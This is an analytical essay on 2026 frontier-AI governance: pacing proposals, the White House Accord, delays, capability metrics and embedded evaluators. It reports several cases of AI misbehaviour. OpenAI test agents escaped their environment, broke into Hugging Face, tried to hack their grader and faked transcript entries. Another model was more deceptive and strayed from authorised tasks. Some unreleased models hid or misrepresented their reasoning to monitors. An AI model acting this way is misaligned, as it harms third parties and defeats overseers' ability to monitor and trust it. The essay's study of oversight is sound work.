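In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt frontier development, and promised to help build the systems a credible pause would need. A day earlier OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone. At the time, those systems did not exist and no government had set the rules OpenAI said it would accept. Both positions left the companies free to carry on for the time being, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) presented them as rival approaches.

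According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks that summer to comply with US export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after US officials decided it had similar capabilities. The suspension and the delay presumably cost both companies sales, but they are not evidence of restraint because neither company chose them.

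On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and several chief scientists and co-founders signed it. The signatories said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

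The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected the objections that followed within two days. Critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling and of naivety about China, and pointed out that the industry could in theory stop the work itself instead of asking Washington to stop it. The last objection applies to Amodei more than to most of the others who signed because he, unlike an ordinary engineer, can change his company's pace. But he controls only one company, and the letter was about the whole frontier.

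Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about aligning dangerous ones. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

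Nobody was hurt in that incident, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic unilaterally committed to only the first step. This made a future slowdown easier to verify but did not start one, because Anthropic made no matching commitment on the second step, which would limit the rate of progress.

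Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed Amodei's call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Their support matters somewhat because a company's willingness to pause depends partly on what it believes about its competitors. But the support was easy to give, since even a company that meant to race could endorse a joint slowdown in the hope that its competitors would slow down.

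Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

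Here a leading company gave up a flagship launch because of the kind of evidence that OpenBrain's executives explained away in *AI 2027*. The setback was fairly short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A company that shelves a release can also still use the model in its own research, and most of the danger in that scenario comes from internal use.

### An accord without a speed limit

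The day after that report, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord's title therefore does not limit it to systems far beyond human ability.

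The signatories agreed that companies should have four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
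- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

They also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The text leaves open turning the four layers into law later, but it creates no legal duty. Gan points out that it also sets no penalties, does not require companies to publish audit results and does not address how fast they may develop AI. Trump called the text "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

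At the invented firm, the accord would help with the manager who softened the testers' finding, because the board's committee could learn the facts independently, but it would not help the chief executive who believes the finding and fears a rival two months behind. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thinks his reaction treated the matter as settled.

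A private agreement to slow down would have conflicted with competition law, which exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. Amodei had warned in September that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. The companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so they could slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

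Some lawyers think the companies need an exemption less than this dispute suggests. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already offers several routes to joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Those routes would more easily cover sharing test methods or agreeing on how to audit a model than jointly deciding to delay the next one. By the autumn, the government had neither limited the pace of development nor made it safe for the companies to agree on a limit themselves. Their failure to slow down together is therefore poor evidence that they did not want to.

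### What six weeks buys

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. Basu reports that a leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders in a listed company can sell as soon as they hear of a delay, which may make it harder for the company to slow down. Altman said that OpenAI would put off its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and those investors would expect growth too.

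Eleven days after the offering, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Investors do not seem to have reacted badly. By 4 December, Anthropic's shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. Share prices move for many reasons, so this shows only that the announcement did not cause a collapse.

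Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The estimate comes from the project's mathematical model of AI progress, which it uses to compare how far different policies move future milestones. The estimated delay is so small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can still use existing models to look for better algorithms, and any they find will improve the postponed run. The project believes its model slightly underestimates the delay. It also favours a much longer pause than Amodei does, which gives it no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic but is also a reason for some caution about its figure.

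Both descriptions of the delay can be right. Six weeks is a long time to sell against a competitor's newer product, and Anthropic may have given up some of its commercial position. The delay's effect on when AI becomes dangerous is a separate question that depends on how much research continues in the meantime.

A shorter wait can therefore do more if it affects the research itself. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research. If it kept the wait throughout takeoff, its researchers' AI assistants would be about two weeks out of date, which matters more as the assistants take over more of the work. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

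| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might be able to avoid much of the delay by improving its models in many small steps.

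Anthropic took other measures that the two-to-three-day figure leaves out. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the company had also decided to move a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That transfer may matter more than the delay, because it slows capabilities research and speeds up alignment and safety research. Holding back releases has a less certain effect on the race, since OpenBrain also withheld Agent-2 from the public while using it to build Agent-3.

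### A number for companies to agree on

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

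Such an agreement needs a measure that every company can calculate and competitors can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower scores are better. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that can be computed for any language model on the same passages. For example, companies might agree not to train a model with a score below 6 until outside testers have approved its safeguards.

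Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A model can become much better at programming or hacking this way without predicting ordinary text any better, so a company at the limit would have a reason to put its computing power into training whose gains the measure could not detect.

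The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. OpenAI's limits and some of Amodei's proposals would require someone to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for its models, and the project doubts that anyone can yet do this reliably. A cap avoids that judgement, but a company could still get more research out of the computing power it is allowed, and someone would have to decide which computing counts as research.

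The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is a small sign of good faith, because two close competitors publicly discussed how to measure a limit on themselves and one released figures to help. However, the limit did not yet exist, and companies that wanted to look cooperative without slowing down could disagree about measurement for a long time. Serious negotiators would also have to settle how to measure it.

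### Who gains from a speed limit

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The charge is plausible because established companies can afford audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than new ones can. A law that slowed the whole frontier would also give the companies already there longer to profit from their current models. The request for an exemption from competition law makes the charge more plausible, because established companies could use the exemption to protect themselves.

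Amodei had expected this. In September he wrote that Anthropic had supported regulation even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. The terms he proposed in November are a better answer than that history. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting any federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas and companies that obeyed the law still liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. A company looking for protection would more likely ask for one national standard that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

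The proposed duties would also target frontier companies and their most capable models, so they would have little effect on a small firm building on someone else's model. Sacks has a point about new companies trying to reach the frontier, because the duties would affect them more.

A company's motive for supporting the rule is a poor guide to whether the rule is good. In Gan's calculations, a common rule serves the companies' joint interests, so a company might ask for the same law whether it cared only about profit or only about safety. Opponents of the plan who agree that something should slow the companies down still need to explain what else would.

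### Two readings of the record

The table lists the main acts of restraint in date order. It leaves out the delays that the government imposed.

| Act | What it cost | Did it bind rivals? | Could the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter (July 2026) | Little beyond criticism | No | It contained no commitment to reverse |
| Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators (September) | Some secrecy and control | No | Yes, at a cost to its reputation |
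| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | An October launch | No | Yes, and a successor followed in November |
| White House Accord (September) | The price of controls and audits | Six companies signed, without penalties | Yes |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | At least six weeks on its next model | No | It could restart early, but not recover the lost time |
| Anthropic pauses general releases (November) | Sales of new models | No | Yes |
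| Anthropic's 14-day wait (November) | Slightly older AI for its researchers | No | Yes, it is an experiment |
| OpenAI proposes capability limits (November) | Nothing yet | Only if they agree | It is only a proposal |

On one reading, the scenarios were too pessimistic about developers. In *AI 2027*, only the companies trailing OpenBrain ask for regulation. In reality, some of the strongest companies asked for limits, and two of them accepted losses before any law required them to. OpenAI acted on test results. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, but Amodei says no incident prompted the company's training delay.

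The companies also had a warning that OpenBrain lacked. The Hugging Face incident made misaligned behaviour public while the damage was still small, and Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Its effect was much like that of the hospital deaths in Veld's variant, where the companies are close together and an early accident makes people more careful. If this explains the difference, the scenarios may have been more wrong about how much evidence executives would have early on than about how executives behave without it.

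Amodei offers a more general reason for optimism, which he calls a "race to the top". Many of the people Anthropic hired came because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In this account, competition for staff and customers raises safety standards, at least in part. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure can also lower them, and that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic's example draws competitors into the race on capabilities as well as the race on safety, and even its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". He also calls Anthropic's record mixed, because some of its decisions put safety before short-term gain and others did not.

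On the other reading, these steps are too small to count against the scenarios, and Amodei's own standard supports that view. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, the training delay adds less than 1% of a year. Even the 60 to 90 day wait, if written into law and applied generously, would add less than half a year. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, and wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

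Leading developers have given up launches and weeks of training with competitors only months behind, which is enough to reject the strongest form of the assumption, that developers never slow down under competition. *AI 2027* relies on a narrower assumption, that executives will not slow down when doing so would lose them their lead. Nobody has yet faced that choice in public. Even the scenario's fictional chief executive, with a two-month lead, could have delayed six weeks without losing it.

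A harder test would come if Anthropic extended a delay after losing its lead to a competitor, or if OpenAI stopped using a shelved model in its own research. In the first case, Anthropic would be doing more than its policy requires, since the policy requires a delay only while Anthropic is ahead.

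## Why oversight arrives late inside companies and governments

A company will delay a model over a safety problem only if someone with the authority to delay it hears about the problem in time and believes it. The invented firm's testers found the deleted records, but their finding would usually have to pass through a manager, an executive, and a lawyer who decides what is confidential before it reached a public official who could order a stop. The finding can stop at any of these points, even if everyone acts in good faith, and the law may not require the firm to report it at all.

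### How much proof is enough

The burden of proof can matter more than the finding, as it does at OpenBrain. Suppose the firm's staff think there is a 20% chance that the model is deliberately hiding its mistakes. Work continues if the testers have to show that this is more likely than not, but stops if the firm has to show that the chance is below 5%. The two rules lead to opposite decisions for any estimate between 5% and 50%. More testing may not settle the matter, since a result twice as likely from a deceptive model as from an honest one would raise the estimate to only 33%.

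The people who describe such a finding to their superiors may also gain from a release. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were acceptably safe. Anthropic had just updated two models after complaints that included high costs and too many refusals. Managers hear about too much caution much sooner than about too little, because customers notice a refusal immediately and nobody outside the company notices a skipped test.

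Staff give conflicting accounts of whether warnings reach executives. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". Fortune (2026) reports that another researcher, Marks, said publicly that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If Coxon and Marks are right, warnings already reach the top, and a better route to the chief executive would change little. But several employees of frontier developers told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These accounts may describe different companies. An executive could also fear AI in general but underrate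 a particular fault in the latest model.

Warnings can also reach a government and have little effect. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a US government-commissioned report that recorded serious safety concerns among staff at leading developers. Almost two years later, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, 2026) reported that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress".

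### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how warnings can be ignored without greed or dishonesty. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 although engineers had warned about the rubber seals in its booster rockets. A seal failed, and all seven people on board died. Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the safety rules, although many people believed they had knowingly broken them under schedule pressure.

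Engineers first found damage to a space shuttle booster seal in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They investigated, judged the risk acceptable and approved further flights. When more damage appeared, they compared it with damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group finds something unexpected, finds a reason to accept it, and then treats it as normal. She also described "structural secrecy", in which the division of work in an organisation leaves each person with only part of the evidence, even though nobody has decided to hide the rest.

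The engineers' growing confidence was partly reasonable. If the O-ring fault had destroyed one flight in ten, there would have been only about an 8% chance that all 24 flights before Challenger's last would survive. At one in fifty, the chance would have been about 62%. The record was evidence against a very large risk, but it couldn't rule out a smaller one that was still far too high. It also included few launches on cold days.

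The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged them, and their own managers overruled them. NASA normally expected a contractor to show that a launch was safe, but one of the engineers later testified that he and his colleagues had to prove it was unsafe. They could not, partly because they had concentrated on the flights with damaged booster seals. A presidential commission later compared all the flights and found damage on all four with seal temperatures of 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 at 19°C or above. NASA and its contractor already had these figures before the launch, and they would have made the engineers' case much stronger.

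If Vaughan is right, replacing reckless executives with careful ones may not help much, because careful people can also get used to faults. It helps more to decide in advance which results will stop the work, and to give someone the job of collecting warnings from every team.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei later gave this incident as one of his reasons for wanting a slowdown. OpenAI's published chronology shows how long its staff took to realize that the signs were related.

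| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The chronology mentions no wider response |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a test in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
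| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of a shared software service | They took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Monitoring did not alert the researchers to the attack | The tests continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | They connected their agents to the attack and stopped the tests |
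| 21 July | The link was clear | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sign to understand what had happened, and the victim announced the break-in first. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about it or did not see why it mattered. This is close to what Vaughan meant by structural secrecy.

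The evidence was also ambiguous. The agents' task was to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do, so signs of hacking could easily have looked like the test working as planned. After 5 July, staff fixed a security problem, reported it to the software's maker and restarted the tests two days later. The agents then found another weakness in the same software. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

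Normalisation of deviance explains only part of this. NASA's engineers saw similar damage for years, while the signs at OpenAI appeared over weeks and reached different people, who had little time to get used to them. The shuttle's seals also deviated from a clear design standard, but developers are still working out what normal behaviour is for a group of AI agents. And a model's safe record is weaker evidence than a shuttle's, because the next model may behave quite differently.

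A more basic difference is that AI agents, unlike a rubber seal, can falsify the records an organisation uses to learn about them. OpenAI asked two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 7% of the agents' transcripts contained entries the agents had deliberately faked, all of them small trials.

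METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the agents between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement excluded the earlier warnings, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's response. The chronology of what OpenAI's staff knew therefore comes from OpenAI itself. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company also did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents.

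OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's findings, except for the broad terms of the agreement. METR says it disclosed every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits it knew that a tough investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgements about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI became more open during the work. The researchers had planned to spend two days there, but after they reported gaps in their data, the company invited them back twice and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to 1,300.

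### Models that the public never sees

Outside testers often receive a model only in its final form, shortly before release. The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught this incident, which began much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also interfere with its successor's training while still unknown outside the company.

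Anthropic has a similar unreleased model, called Model 2, that its staff use heavily for programming and generating data. The public knows about it only because Anthropic described it in a risk report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it had no plans to release the model, so a law that required testing before release would not apply to it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain uses the same gap to keep Agent-2 from British testers. Anthropic's disclosure counts in its favour by comparison.

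The gap could soon widen. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Her sources said the best unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and were hard, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

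As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Keeping a dangerous model inside the company would stop outsiders from misusing it, but it would also prevent independent researchers and customers from finding faults that the company had missed. The public cannot check whether Mills's sources are right, because the test results, like the models, are secret.

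Companies' public documents do little to fill the gap. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample left out developers that were not listed in December 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which often discuss misalignment. Even so, some large developers evidently tell the public much more about familiar risks than about losing control of their systems.

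### Ways around the chain of command

If warnings fail because managers soften them, protecting staff who bypass those managers should help. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has done this since January 2026. When staff who work on the most serious risks report a substantial danger to the authorities, the law bars developers from punishing them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with directors at least every quarter. These protections might have let the testers report their finding without relying on a manager who had a launch bonus.

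The law would have been less useful at OpenAI in June, because a whistleblower has to recognise a danger before reporting it, and on-call staff who knew about the message board did not think it was serious enough to stop the test. A log of odd incidents across all teams might have helped more, because it could have revealed a pattern in several minor signs, as happened when the commission compared all the shuttle flights. The Decoder reported that, after the attack, METR asked developers to keep such logs and have the worst incidents investigated in depth. METR had already found dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies while preparing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

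Developers have also begun to let outsiders work among their staff. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, and that it cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is for evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

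METR's first findings showed that a company can withhold important evidence even without a veto over the conclusions. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason in a race, so competition limits oversight even when a company is fairly cooperative. METR could at least tell readers that the evidence was missing and whether its findings depended on it. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

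OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more when progress is fast, because a warning about a model could appear after the company has used that model to build its successor.

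Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, during training and internal use as well as in tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed that they may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

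Altman had promised outside assessors "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Outsiders can now see work that almost nobody outside the companies saw a year ago, but each company still decides how much they see.

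### Examiners without penalties

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank examiners are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He thinks METR's position is closer to that of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In his view, companies would soon slow down if the government held them liable when their products hacked websites. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR has disclosed close social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees.

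Courts and regulators cannot penalise an offence until someone discovers it. OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, and might have taken longer to find out if Hugging Face had not already announced the break-in. Evaluators inside a company can find such problems earlier and gather the facts that a court or regulator would need. Liability alone would still encourage a company to take more care, but it would work less well against harm that nobody traces back to the company.

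Evaluators can also have some influence without legal power. After METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it expected the company to revise the public version in line with their discussions (METR, 2026). Publicity can change behaviour more widely. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after a rule made them report those emissions. Because reporting was mandatory, this example supports compulsory disclosure more than voluntary access.

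Karpf's comparison with Enron also suggests that penalties are not enough. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, worked under securities law and could face prosecution, which eventually destroyed the firm. But it earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than auditing, so it had good reason not to upset its client. Bank examiners with legal powers can also be slow. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that Fed supervisors had identified problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

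Who pays the evaluators also matters. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

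Karpf is right that none of these evaluators can stop a company that wants to continue. But as Mowshowitz notes, Amodei also wants the law to require embedded evaluators and to leave companies liable for harm. Karpf and Amodei differ mainly on whether voluntary access will lead to such a law or give politicians an excuse not to pass one.

### Laws written for slower technology

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, uses the Act as an example of rules that take years to write for a technology that changes in months. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to December 2027 and August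 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

The first of these postponements lasts 16 months. In 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about four months, a pace that, if sustained, would allow four such steps during the postponement. Version numbers are a crude measure of progress, but regulators will apply the rules to systems quite unlike those legislators had in mind.

The postponement affects frontier developers less than it seems to, because most of the high-risk duties concern particular uses of AI. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. European institutions can change a law quickly when enough governments and companies want the change. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it took effect eight months later, in July 2026,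 days before the original deadline.

In the United States, Congress has not passed a general safety law for frontier developers, and the White House Accord is voluntary. The most specific duties come from California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company raising tens of billions. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days.

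California's law covers unreleased models, so it closes part of the gap that OpenBrain exploited. But it would probably not have sped up the response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the public a day after discovering its role, well within the law's 15-day deadline. The delay came before that discovery, when no legal deadline applied. The attack might not have counted as a critical incident anyway, because the law's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A quarterly summary would also have been too slow, since the attack ended just 16 days after the June alert.

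Governments can act much faster when they already have the power to do so. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data less than two weeks after a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' information. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it about a month later, after making changes. In the summer of 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. AI insiders' warnings had received little attention at the White House in February, but it signed an accord with six companies ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

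The Italian and American officials used existing privacy and export laws, so they did not have to wait for a new law on AI safety. They also knew that the products existed. An agency with equally strong powers over internal use could not act against a model like Model 2 until its developer, an evaluator or a whistleblower told the agency about the model.

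## Rivalry between states and the scenario of an agreement

Italy's regulator could make OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT, but nobody can give the United States or China such an order. Two companies that want to slow down together can ask their government for a law that binds both, whereas governments can only make promises to each other, and each has to judge for itself whether the other is keeping them.

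States can also compete in ways that most firms cannot. A company that stole a rival's model or wrecked its data centre would expect to face legal action, while espionage and sabotage are routine work for intelligence agencies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American AI infrastructure relies on data centre components made in China, many of which are vulnerable to tampering. The stakes are also higher for states. A company that loses a race may go bankrupt, but a government that expects to lose may fear that its rival will soon dominate it militarily, and it might attack while it still can.

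Rival states sometimes restrain themselves. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on this with talks about other military uses of AI. However, both countries gave up fairly little by making this promise, and neither has to let the other inspect anything. They would have to give up far more to slow down AI research.

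### The argument for racing

In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the reasoning behind such proposals and argue that racing is against the interests of every country, including the likely winner. The case for racing holds only if being ahead matters, the rival is unwilling to stop, and winning is safe enough.

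Supporters think the lead matters because AGI would give whoever controlled it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that dominance might require a very long lead. If AI improves through 30 levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Long leads are also hard to keep. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only the top level would keep out a determined state. A country that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

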